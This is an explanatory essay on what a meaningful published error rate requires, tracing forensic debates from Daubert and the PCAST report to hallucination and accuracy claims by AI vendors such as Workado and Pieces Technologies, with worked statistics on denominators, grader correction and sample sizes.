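# What a meaningful published error rate for an AI system would require

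## Why do courts ask for error rates?

An error rate is the number of errors a method makes divided by the number of chances it had to make one. Federal judges in the United States have had reason to ask forensic experts for that figure since 1993, when the Supreme Court listed it among the factors to consider before admitting scientific testimony. Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) voluntarily publish similar figures, usually as one percentage, and in both fields an impressive figure can be uninformative.

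Fingerprint examiners used to claim an error rate of zero. In January 2003 an FBI examiner, Agent Meagher, demonstrated a match on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, and the reporter asked him what the chances were that it was still not the right person. He answered "Zero." *More than Zero* (Cole, 2005) reprints the exchange and cites a brief in which government lawyers told a federal court that the error rate of fingerprint identification "remains zero".

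Workado, a software company, advertised its AI Content Detector as "98 percent" accurate at telling whether a person or a chatbot had written a text. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, alleged that the detector was 53% accurate on general-purpose content in independent testing. According to the complaint, quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025), the underlying model had learned from abstracts of scholarly articles, and Workado had never tested it on the marketing copy and plain prose that its customers typically submit. A figure of 98% could be correct for scholarly abstracts and still be useless to someone checking a blog post.

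### What an examiner decides

Fingerprint examination is a type of what forensic scientists call feature comparison. An examiner compares a sample from a crime scene with one from a known source and judges from their shared features whether they came from the same source. With fingerprints, the crime-scene sample is a latent print, typically partial or smudged, and the known sample is a clean print from a suspect's finger. With guns, the examiner looks at the fine marks that a barrel scrapes into a bullet, or that other parts of the gun press into the cartridge case, the metal shell that holds the powder.

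The examiner usually gives one of three answers. An identification means the samples came from the same source, and an elimination (fingerprint examiners say "exclusion") means they did not. "Inconclusive" means the evidence supports neither conclusion.

No measurement settles whether two sets of marks came from the same gun. The professional association of firearms examiners lets its members declare a common origin when the marks are in "sufficient agreement", which it defines as agreement so close that another tool could not, as a practical matter, have made the mark. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and engineers that advised the White House, pointed out that this definition is circular. An examiner can follow the rule for thirty years without learning how often it leads to the wrong gun.

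Thirty years of casework don't help establish an error rate, because casework rarely comes with ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the examiner. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified to an error rate of one per 11 million cases, because the FBI had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. As PCAST observed, this calculation assumes that every mistake had been discovered. When FBI researchers later tested examiners on prints whose source the researchers knew, the error rate was roughly one in several hundred.

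### From *Daubert* to the PCAST report

Under *Frye v. United States* (1923), judges admitted a technique if the relevant field accepted it. This test is weak when the field consists of the technique's own practitioners. Bitemark examiners, for example, believe in bitemark examination. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court dropped general acceptance as the test for federal courts and made the trial judge a gatekeeper, who must decide whether the reasoning behind the testimony is scientifically valid. The Court suggested that judges consider whether anyone has tested the technique, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its "known or potential" rate of error is, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. Six years later, in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael*, the Court extended the gatekeeping duty to experts who rely on experience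 rather than science.

The Court did not explain how to measure an error rate or how low it should be. Cole thinks the wording was muddled, since most scientists who talk about error mean measurement error, the gap between a measured value and the true one. A physicist would struggle to name an "error rate" for a finding. But litmus paper and pregnancy tests do have error rates, and fingerprint identification is much more like them because it is a routine procedure with a short list of possible results, each right or wrong.

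Defendants began to challenge fingerprint evidence in 1999. When pressed for an error rate, the government said it was zero. Cole argues that examiners responded to the new error-rate factor by making claims even harder to defend than their earlier ones. One way to defend the zero was to blame every known mistake on the examiner and none on the method. PCAST later attributed part of this confusion to the word "error", which suggests fault in law. In science, it also includes wrong answers that occur by chance when someone applies a procedure correctly. The difference matters little to a defendant, since either kind of error can produce a false match.

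Judges did not treat the factor as decisive either. In *United States v. Llera Plaza* (2002), a federal judge in Pennsylvania recounted his finding that the fingerprint method satisfied only one *Daubert* factor "in significant fashion", namely acceptance among fingerprint examiners, but he still let the examiners testify.

When DNA evidence first reached the courts in the late 1980s, people called it infallible too, but in 1989 a New York court threw it out because laboratories had no validated rules for declaring a match. Scientists rebuilt the method and could then use it to check other forensic methods. In 2002 the FBI ran DNA tests on hairs from 170 comparisons in its own criminal cases. In 11% of the matches its examiners had made under the microscope, the hairs came from different people.

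Two years later fingerprint matching had its own public failure. FBI examiners matched a print from a bag of detonators, found after the Madrid train bombings, to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The government's affidavit called the match a "100% identification". Two more examiners verified it, and an independent expert agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before the FBI withdrew the match and apologised; the Spanish police had attributed the print to an Algerian man. Cole listed 22 fingerprint misattributions in the public record and thought there were many more.

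In 2009 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the whole of forensic science and concluded that courts were admitting much forensic evidence without any meaningful validation or determination of error rates. It blamed the system more than individual bad examiners, but it did not tell judges what adequate evidence would look like. PCAST tried to do so in its 2016 report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, after President Obama asked it for advice in 2015.

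Courts need an error rate even when the defence can cross-examine the expert, mostly because jurors without one tend to assume that errors are extremely rare. *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* (Koehler, 2018) describes a study that asked people how often forensic examiners err. The median guesses ranged from one in 100,000 for document examination to one in 10 million for DNA. Jurors also can't judge what a match is worth by looking at it. In *United States v. Yee* (1991), an early DNA case, Judge John Potter wrote that a jury given no probability cannot tell whether the shared pattern is as ordinary as two eyes in a portrait or as singular as the Mona Lisa.

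### What PCAST asked for

PCAST distinguished two kinds of validity. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown that it can work in principle. Validity as applied means that the examiner in a particular case used the method properly and described the result without exaggeration. The distinction follows Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which separately requires reliable methods and their reliable application.

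DNA analysis shows why it matters both whether a method is sound and how reliably people carry it out. The chance that two people share a full profile is tiny, so the method is sound. But laboratories also mix up and contaminate samples, and these errors may be hundreds of times more common than a coincidental match. Success on an easy version of a task also doesn't establish success on a harder one. For example, an analyst who passes tests on DNA from a single person may still misinterpret mixtures from several people.

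PCAST wanted evidence of accuracy, repeatability and reproducibility to establish foundational validity. Repeatability is how often an examiner gives the same answer when shown the same case again, and reproducibility is how often different examiners agree on the same case. Neither guarantees accuracy, since a whole profession can be consistently wrong.

Where a method consists of well-defined steps, testers can check each step. Where it depends on judgement, PCAST saw only one option, the black-box study: give many examiners many cases with known answers, ignore how they reason, and count how often they are right. Its model was an FBI study with 169 fingerprint examiners and 744 pairs of prints. PCAST also set conditions for such studies:

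- enough examiners, and samples as varied and as poor in quality as those in real cases
- nobody in contact with the examiners knows the answers
- the researchers fix the design and the analysis in advance
- the people who run or oversee the study have no stake in the result
- other scientists can get the data
- more than one group finds much the same thing

PCAST found that fingerprint analysis met its standard, but warned that the false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on one good study and 1 in 18 based on another. Firearms analysis fell short because PCAST accepted only one study of it, which found a false positive rate of about 1 in 66. Bitemark analysis clearly failed to meet the standard.

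For validity as applied, PCAST wanted regular tests on realistic samples to prove that the individual examiner could do the work, and it wanted the laboratory notes open to review. It also wanted the expert to report the measured error rates and not claim greater accuracy than they support. If a method gives a false match once in 50 tries, the witness should not imply that a particular match is more certain than that.

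### The Justice Department's reply

The Justice Department, which employs the FBI's examiners and the prosecutors who call them as witnesses, announced in 2016 that it would not follow PCAST's recommendations. It gave its full reasons in a later statement, which cites court rulings up to November 2020. By then, nobody still defended the old claim of a zero error rate. The Department agreed that every method has some rate of error, and its rules now forbid examiners to say otherwise.

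The Department disputed how an error rate must be established. It did not call any single PCAST condition controversial, but it denied that a study must satisfy all of them to count. PCAST had pointed to drug and device trials as a model, and the Department noted that the official guidance on those trials is expressly non-binding. The international standard for testing laboratories likewise lets each laboratory design its own validation. The Department preferred the approach of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which had reviewed the fingerprint literature as a whole on the theory that studies with different weaknesses can support one another. Using that approach, the Department counted about twenty firearms studies and put their false positive rates between zero and just over 1%.

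The Department's second argument was that no single rate fits all laboratories, examiners and cases. A study's result depends on who took part, how hard the samples were, whether the participants knew it was a test, and how the researchers classified the answers. Black-box studies also leave out the colleague who checks the work in a real laboratory. In a fingerprint study in Miami-Dade, researchers sent 17 false identifications to other participants for verification, and none of the 15 responses they received confirmed the error.

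PCAST (2017) had already responded to an earlier round of objections in a January 2017 addendum, after hearing from 26 organisations and individuals and reviewing more than 400 papers they cited. It reported that many respondents had said validity could be established in other ways, but none had named a way that would work for a method based on judgement. The Justice Department had complained that PCAST overlooked relevant studies, but in December 2016 it told the panel that it had no more to suggest. PCAST said that training and accreditation are valuable but cannot show how often the method gives the wrong answer.

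The Department is right that an error rate from a study does not automatically apply in a court case. PCAST partly accepts this, since it asks the expert to show that the study's samples resemble the evidence in the case. But if volunteers' performance in a study is no evidence of how other examiners perform, then neither are the twenty studies with low rates, which the Department offers as a good indicator of the "potential rate of error" that *Daubert* mentions. The point about verification is fair, and researchers can test it by including the second examiner in the study and counting the errors that remain.

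Pooling studies helps only if their flaws differ. Several of the firearms studies used closed sets, in which the true source of every questioned bullet was among the samples, so each match an examiner made gave a hint about the rest. PCAST found that such designs had understated false positives and inconclusive answers by more than a hundredfold. More studies of the same design would repeat the understatement. The Department answers that real evidence also arrives in groups, and that these studies used guns made one after another on the same machinery, which are unusually hard to tell apart. Those are decent reasons to run both kinds of study, but weak reasons to quote the lower error rates from closed sets.

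### What the rates measure

People who argue about a "false positive rate" sometimes mean different fractions. Suppose a method sorts 100,000 cases into positive and negative, and 1 case in 1,000 is truly positive. The method catches 95% of the true positives and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Every case then falls into one of four cells: true positive, false negative, false positive, or true negative.

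| | Called positive | Called negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Truly negative | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the method calls positive, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. The false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that it calls negative, here 5 out of 100, or 5%. The method's sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that it calls positive, here 95%. For a firearms examiner, a "positive" is an identification, and a truly negative case is a pair of bullets from different guns. The table has no column for "inconclusive", which is a serious omission.

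Both of these rates are calculated along the rows, so they measure how often the method gives a particular answer when the truth is known. A juror, or anyone who has just received a positive result, needs to know how likely that result is to be right, which is calculated down a column. Here that probability is 95 out of 1,094, or about 9%. The method wrongly flags only one negative case in a hundred, but there are so many negative cases that false positives far outnumber true positives.

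It is easy to mix up rows and columns, and the Department of Justice does so in its list of firearms studies. For one study of bullets, the column headed "False Positive Rate" gives 0.40%. A footnote explains that this is 11 false identifications divided by all 2,745 identifications, which makes it the share of positive calls that were wrong. The false positive rate would instead divide by the number of different-gun comparisons, and the study did not report that rate. The distinction matters because the share of positive calls that are wrong depends heavily on how many true matches the researchers put into the test, and with plenty of them it will look small for almost any examiner.

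The same calculation has a compact form, which PCAST gives in an appendix. Divide the sensitivity by the false positive rate. The result is a likelihood ratio, which says how much more probable a positive call is when the case is truly positive than when it is not. Here it is 0.95 / 0.01 = 95. Then take the odds against a true positive before the test, which are 999 to 1. The chance that a positive call is right equals

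likelihood ratio / (likelihood ratio + odds against) = 95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%.

If the odds beforehand are even, perhaps because other evidence already points to the suspect, the same method gives a chance of 95 / 96, or about 99%. If the police found the suspect by searching a database of 100,000 people, some statisticians would put the odds against at 100,000 to 1, and the chance falls to about 0.1%. The method and its error rates are the same in all three cases. PCAST noted that people can disagree wildly about the starting odds in a trial, and that some commentators would rather give the jury the measured rates and let it weigh them against the other evidence.

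Overall accuracy, the figure vendors prefer, hides all of this. The method in the table gets 98,996 of 100,000 cases right, so an advertiser could call it 99% accurate, but a program that always answered "negative" would be 99.9% accurate.

### Why AI claims invite the same questions

"98 percent accurate" has the same defect, because it combines two kinds of error, flagging an essay that a student wrote herself and passing one that a machine wrote. The 53% figure that discredited Workado's claim is also ambiguous. The FTC describes it as accuracy on general-purpose content, whereas Truth in Advertising says that the tool correctly identified AI-generated text 53.2% of the time, which would be its sensitivity. Both compare the result to a coin toss, but the comparison doesn't hold if the figure is sensitivity, since a detector that caught 53% of machine-written text and hardly ever flagged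 human writing would be far better than a coin.

A vendor who divides known complaints by total uses is repeating the casework calculation that gave one error in 11 million. Most current AI should be tested the way human examiners are. PCAST allowed automated methods to be tested step by step, provided that someone had defined the steps in detail. Nobody has written down the workings of a large neural network as rules that a tester could check one at a time, so the practical course is to treat it as a black box and count its errors against ground truth. How much testing is enough remains unsettled. The FTC's final order against Workado in August 2025 requires "competent and reliable evidence" for any claim about how well the company's detectors work, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), advised its clients that the standards for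 such evidence are still developing.

AI is much easier to test on a large number of cases than human examiners are. Finding 169 fingerprint examiners willing to work through a long set of comparisons is a large undertaking. A software company can run its program on many thousands of cases, and repeat each one, for little more than the cost of running the program and establishing the right answers. It therefore has much less excuse for the small samples that have been a persistent problem in the forensic studies.

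Other differences make an AI error rate more fragile. In the FBI's fingerprint study, no two examiners made the same false identification, so a second examiner is a useful check, but a second copy of a program is a poor check on the first because both have the same faults. Software also changes faster than people do. An examiner's skill this month is a fair guide to next month's, but a vendor can replace the model behind a product overnight without changing the product's name or the percentage in its advertising.

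## What must a claimed error rate specify?

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells hospitals software that summarises each patient's condition and treatment for the staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that a generative AI system produces. Doctors rely on these summaries, so a hospital would care about that rate, but to use it the hospital would need to know which mistakes Pieces called severe, what the 100,000 units were, who checked them and how many they checked.

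In September 2024 Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, announced a settlement with Pieces. In a press release, his office called the company's metrics "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals, at least four of which were sending Pieces patient data in real time. The office gave no estimate of its own. Pieces denied any wrongdoing, and the settlement did not decide who was right. In a statement quoted in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, Pieces said it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate" and accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement.

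Pieces paid no penalty but agreed to conditions on its marketing, which the law firm WilmerHale summarizes in *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*. For five years, whenever Pieces uses a metric to market its generative AI, it must either disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Requiring disclosure is sensible, but the auditor option weakens the requirement, because a hospital could receive an audited percentage without learning what it measures.

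The advertised rate had also changed. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced a severe hallucination rate of "less than 0.1%". By the time of the settlement, it was claiming a "critical" rate below 0.001% and a "severe" rate below 1 per 100,000, Healthcare Dive reported. These two limits are equal, and a hundred times lower than the 2023 figure. The software may have improved that much, and the chief executive did say in 2023 that the error rate was improving rapidly. But a narrower definition of "severe" could have lowered the rate just as much, and a buyer comparing the 2023 and later figures couldn't tell which had happened.

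### What counts as an error?

An AI summary can contain a false statement, leave out something the reader needed, or attribute a true statement to the wrong source. A company that counts only false statements will report a lower error rate than one that counts all three. It can lower the rate further by counting only the false statements that could hurt someone.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted several kinds of error in the same set of notes. A language model wrote 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations, and doctors compared each note with its transcript. They counted a hallucination for each sentence in the note that the transcript didn't support, and an omission for each clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note left out. Either error was "major" if, left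 uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The doctors found 191 hallucinations, 84 of them major, and 1,712 omissions, 286 of them major. A vendor who advertised only the software's "major hallucination rate" would leave out 77% of its major errors.

The same gap affects a newer and much larger measurement. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a study of Epic IP Insights, a tool that a seven-hospital system used to condense patient records. The researchers reported a hallucination rate of 11.79% and found that the tool had drawn on an average of only 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. The 11.79% excludes anything important that the tool missed in the other 94%.

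Severity is also hard to define. Asgari and colleagues count an error as major if it could change what the doctor does. Abridge, a company that sells software for clinical notes, calls an unsupported claim major if most clinicians would agree that it would most likely harm care or has a non-trivial chance of causing substantial harm. A hallucinated symptom that leads to an unnecessary blood test is major by the first definition but might not be by the second.

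*AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (epocrates, 2026) describes a *JAMA Network Open* study in which physicians gave detailed safety ratings to 100 AI-written hospital summaries. They rated 88 as having no potential for harm, one as likely to cause moderate harm and none as likely to cause severe harm or death. An advertiser could truthfully report an error rate of 12%, 1% or 0% from those ratings, depending on how severe the potential harm must be to count as an error.

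Pieces complained, fairly, that the industry had no standard way to classify hallucinations in hospital summaries by risk. Two years later, *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Gaudet-Blavignac and Lovis, 2026) still described structured methods for assessing such risks as limited. Without a standard, a company has to define "severe" itself, which gives it more reason to publish that definition alongside its error rate.

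A similar dispute over definitions arose in legal research software. Vendors had promised citations free of hallucinations, which can be true as long as every cited case exists. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, used a wider definition that counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a real source that did not support it. By that definition, tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The products have changed since 2024, so these rates are out of date, but a lawyer can still lose a case by relying on a real judgment that does not support the point it is cited for.

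### Errors per what?

Asgari and colleagues divided the 191 hallucinations by the 12,999 sentences in the notes, which gives 1.47%. They divided the 1,712 omissions by the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, which gives 3.45%. Transcripts presumably include greetings and small talk that don't belong in a note, so the omission rate for relevant sentences must be higher than 3.45%. The 84 major hallucinations look less alarming as 0.65% of sentences than as about one for every five notes.

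An invented example shows how much an error rate can depend on the choice of what to count. Suppose a program writes 1,000 summaries about 250 patients. Each summary has about 300 words and makes 20 claims, for a total of about 300,000 words and 20,000 claims. Reviewers find 200 false claims, 10 of which could cause harm, and another 300 claims that are true but cite the wrong document. The 10 potentially harmful claims are in 10 summaries about 10 different patients. The 200 false claims are in 150 summaries about 100 patients, and all 500 faulty claims are in 300 summaries about 160 patients.

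| What counts as an error | Per word | Per claim | Share of summaries affected | Share of patients affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful false claim | 0.003% | 0.05% | 1% | 4% |
| Any false claim | 0.07% | 1% | 15% | 40% |
| Any false or wrongly sourced claim | 0.17% | 2.5% | 30% | 64% |

Every figure in the table is correct, and the largest is about 19,000 times the smallest. A rate for omissions would need another denominator, because a missing fact is not one of the 20,000 claims.

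The best denominator depends on what the reader will do with the figure. Someone who plans to check every claim against the record can use the rate per claim to estimate how many corrections to expect. A doctor who reads one summary before changing a prescription needs to know how often a summary contains a harmful mistake. The rate per patient suits a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, because the harm falls on patients and each patient may have many summaries.

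Pieces probably meant summaries, because its 2023 announcement gave a target of less than one error "in 1 million summaries generated". If so, a rate just under 0.1% would have allowed nearly 1,000 severe hallucinations in the first million summaries. Those summaries covered about 72,000 patients, so nearly 1 patient in 72 could have been affected if each error involved a different person. A rate of 1 per 100,000 words would be a much weaker claim than 1 per 100,000 summaries, because with 300-word summaries it would allow a severe error in one of every 333.

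The count must also say how much of the system it covers. Many AI products first retrieve documents, then write an answer from them, then run a check on the answer. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, combines the error rates of the separate steps into one:

total error = 1 − (1 − retrieval error) × (1 − generation error) × (1 − checking error)

With error rates of 2%, 3% and 1%, the combined error rate is 5.9%. A vendor who quoted only the 3% generation error would report about half of that. The formula assumes that the steps fail independently, which Perrier acknowledges may not hold. It also counts a mistake at any step as a failure of the whole system, although the checking step is meant to catch earlier mistakes. Measuring errors in the output that reaches the user avoids both problems.

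### Who decides what is correct?

Counting errors requires a ground truth, and qualified people disagree about what it is. In Asgari and colleagues' study, two doctors reviewed every sentence, and a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience settled their disagreements. A different rule for settling them would have produced a different error rate. Suppose two reviewers each flag 20 of 1,000 sentences, including 12 that both flag. The error rate is 1.2% if both must object and 2.8% if one objection is enough. A published rate should therefore come with the rule for settling disagreements and how often reviewers needed it.

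Written answer keys can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems that AI companies used for years to compare their models, uses automatic tests to decide whether a solution works. OpenAI audited it and reported in February 2026 that many of the tests it examined rejected correct solutions, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Each correct solution rejected this way counted as an error for the model. When models rarely fail, mistakes in the key can make up much of the remaining error rate.

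Checking outputs by hand is slow, so companies increasingly have a second AI system do the grading. A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company selected summaries at random, had an "adversarial" AI compare them with the medical records and flag any that might contain a severe hallucination, and had a physician review the flagged ones. The physician can throw out false alarms, but nobody checks the summaries that the AI passed, so any severe hallucination it misses isn't counted. If the AI catches half of the severe hallucinations, the real rate is twice the reported one.

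To estimate how many errors the AI misses, Pieces could have physicians read a random sample of the summaries it passed. Because errors are so rare, the sample would have to be very large. Planting known errors in some summaries and counting how many the AI catches would take less work, although planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

Graders also find errors that aren't there. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested a tool at Duke University's health system that answers questions from patients' records. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 split the tool's outputs into claims and check each one against the patient's chart. They then checked every claim by hand for five patients and found that the chart supported most of the claims GPT-4.1 had flagged as errors. Real errors were so rare that false alarms outnumbered them, as in the earlier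 example of 100,000 cases.

The Epic study had a similar weakness. Its automatic detector split the summaries into small units of content and flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units as hallucinations. The researchers had validated the detector against physicians on five summaries, containing 295 units. The detector and the physicians agreed on 96.95% of these units and disagreed on nine, or about 3%. If they disagreed equally often on the rest, the true hallucination rate could be anywhere from 8.7%, if every disagreement was a false alarm, to 14.8%, if every one was a miss. Five summaries are also too few to establish the 3%. Yesil Science's conclusion that the tool "fabricated" nearly one in eight clinical facts is more precise than the evidence allows.

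### How to correct for a faulty grader

There is a standard correction for this problem. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, where doctors want to know how common a disease is but have only an imperfect test for it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it in a form that suits AI graders, and that paper's version needs only the grader's sensitivity and its false positive rate. A "positive" here is an output that the grader flags as an error. Some papers report specificity instead, which is one minus the false positive rate. The formula is

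true error rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

A grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a 5% false positive rate. If it flags 12% of outputs, the corrected error rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 8.2%. As a check, among 1,000 outputs with 82 real errors, the grader would flag about 74 of the errors and about 46 of the 918 correct outputs, for a total of 120, or 12%.

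Uncorrected grading mistakes can make a system's error rate look higher or lower than it is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If a system is right 95% of the time, this grader passes 87% of its answers, so the apparent error rate is 13% instead of 5%. If a system is right half the time, the grader passes 60%, and the apparent error rate is 40% instead of 50%. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when the system is right 75% of the time. A vendor with a good system therefore has a commercial reason to publish the corrected error rate.

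The correction also needs some human-graded outputs to estimate the AI grader's sensitivity and specificity. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, narrowing the uncertainty in the corrected rate to a range of 10 percentage points took about 200 human-graded outputs, even with unlimited AI-graded ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a weak grader increases this uncertainty because the correction's denominator becomes small. With a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%, the correction divides by 0.2, so it multiplies any sampling error in the flagged share by five.

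The correction also assumes that the grader is equally accurate on the human-graded sample and on everything else. Researchers might choose clear-cut cases for the sample because people can label those quickly. The sample would then overstate the grader's sensitivity on harder cases, and the corrected error rate would be too low.

The method cannot measure very low rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether items from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. On pairs with known answers, the judge recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. Its false positive rate was therefore about 3.2%, and whenever it called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the researchers set the corrected figure to zero. Such a zero means only that false positives could account for all the pairs the judge called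 similar.

A grader with a 3.2% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 3,200 of 100,000 correct summaries. Subtracting the expected false alarms from the total flags could not reliably reveal one severe hallucination, because a tiny error in the estimated rate would change the result by more than one. Pieces was therefore right to have a physician review the flags.

### How many outputs must someone check?

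Suppose now that the checking is perfect, and physicians read n summaries in full without finding a severe hallucination. The true rate could still be above zero, because a clean sample might be luck. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

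(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If the true error rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases would be less than 5%. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p.

So 100 clean cases support a claim of "below 3%". That is the most the *JAMA Network Open* ratings can show about severe harm, and only if the 100 summaries were a fair sample. With 10,000 clean cases the limit is 0.03%, still thirty times the rate that Pieces advertised. To support "less than 1 per 100,000" at this level of confidence, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. If they found one, they would need about 474,000 summaries in total, and if they found three, about 775,000.

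Pieces had enough summaries to choose from, with more than 5.4 million by September 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. But at five minutes each, reading 300,000 summaries would take one physician 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. An AI screen makes the task feasible, but the calculation must then account for the errors it misses. If the screen catches only half of the severe hallucinations, the company needs 600,000 screened summaries without a confirmed error to support the same claim.

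Pieces may have done something like this. A buyer who saw only "<1 per 100,000" had no way to know, and the same figure could have come from a few thousand summaries in which the screen found nothing.

When a test does find errors, both the observed rate and the upper limit are worth reporting. Three errors in 1,000 cases give an observed rate of 0.3%, and the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval is near 0.9%. That interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, whereas the 3/n rule puts the whole 5% on one side. A one-sided limit for the same result is just under 0.8%. Either convention is fine if the publisher names it. PCAST's figure of 1 in 306 for fingerprint examiners was a one-sided upper limit, about twice the rate observed in the FBI study.

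Large denominators can make a sample look bigger than it is, because these formulas assume independent cases. The Epic study's 40,452 units came from only 671 summaries, and a tool that misreads one diagnosis may get several units wrong at once.

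## Should inconclusive answers count as errors?

The one firearms study that PCAST accepted came from the US Department of Energy's Ames Laboratory. *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues, 2014) tested 218 working examiners with cartridge cases from 25 new Ruger pistols of the same model. Each examiner received 15 sets by post. A set held three cases from one pistol and a fourth from either the same pistol or another one. The fourth case came from another pistol in ten of the 15 sets, but the examiners didn't know the proportion. Two comparisons came back blank, and the results of the rest were as follows.

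| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,075 | 11 | 4 | 1,090 |
| Different guns | 22 | 735 | 1,421 | 2,178 |

The bottom row supports three different error rates:

- 22 / 2,178 = 1.0%, if inconclusives stay in the denominator but aren't errors. Baldwin and colleagues reported this figure.
- 22 / 1,443 = 1.5%, if inconclusives drop out altogether. This is PCAST's "1 in 66".
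- 757 / 2,178 = 35%, if every inconclusive is an error.

Suppose the police test a pistol that had nothing to do with the crime. Based on this study, there is a 1% chance that the examiner wrongly links it to the crime scene, a 65% chance that the examiner clears it, and a 34% chance that the examiner reports an inconclusive result. These numbers are undisputed, but people disagree about whether the 34% belongs in an error rate.

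Illegible marks can't account for most of the 34%. Examiners answered "inconclusive" only 1% of the time when both samples came from the same gun, and the marks were about equally good in both groups. Examiners rejected at least one of the three known cases as poorly marked in 6.1% of the same-gun sets and 6.8% of the different-gun sets. They evidently found it much easier to say "same" than "different". Some of this reluctance is reasonable, because two cases from one gun can look different if the gun marked one of them badly.

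Laboratory rules also affect how often examiners answer "inconclusive". Some participants told Baldwin and colleagues that they could not eliminate a gun when all the samples came from the same model and the same type of ammunition. Of the 218 examiners, 96 gave no inconclusive answers on their ten different-gun sets, while 45 answered "inconclusive" on all ten. Those 45 produced 450 of the 735 inconclusives, but they did not affect the 1.5% figure because they never decided a different-gun comparison.

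An inconclusive report can hurt a defendant whose gun was not used in the crime. Gary Wells, a psychologist who co-wrote a later study of the same pattern, said in Iowa State University's *Iowa State Researchers Blow Whistle on Forensic Science Method* that firearms experts were failing to report evidence favourable to the defence, which he called "a terrible injustice".

### Can "I can't tell" be a wrong answer?

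The simplest argument for counting every inconclusive answer as an error is that the researchers know the truth, which is always "same gun" or "different guns". Scientific American's *The Field of Firearms Forensics Is Flawed* compares such a study to a true/false exam, in which "I don't know" earns no marks. But a bullet can be too damaged to show which gun fired it. An examiner who then answers "inconclusive" has done the job properly, unlike one who guesses, even correctly. If that answer counted as much as a false match, examiners would also have a reason to guess.

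Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, argue that an inconclusive answer is correct when the evidence is too poor to support a conclusion and incorrect when the evidence is good enough. By the same reasoning, an identification based on evidence that poor is an error even if it names the right gun. To decide which items can support a conclusion, they suggest asking a panel of experts beforehand or using the majority answer from the study's participants.

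Neither method establishes anything about the bullets. If most examiners call a different-gun pair inconclusive, majority rule makes "inconclusive" the right answer, and an examiner who correctly says "different guns" is marked wrong. Biedermann and Kotsoglou objected in 2021 that the proposal only moves the problem elsewhere. Arkes and Koehler went further that year, arguing that an inconclusive answer can be neither right nor wrong because it is a statement about whether the evidence is sufficient, and no ground truth exists for sufficiency.

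This last claim seems too strong, because there could be such a ground truth. Dorfman and Valliant (2022), in *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis*, imagine a computer that scores how closely the marks on two bullets agree. Researchers would first measure how often each score occurs for pairs from the same gun and for pairs from different guns. If a score is, say, at least eight times as common for one kind of pair as for the other, the evidence supports an answer, and an examiner who says "inconclusive" has made a procedural error, but if the ratio is lower, "inconclusive" is right.

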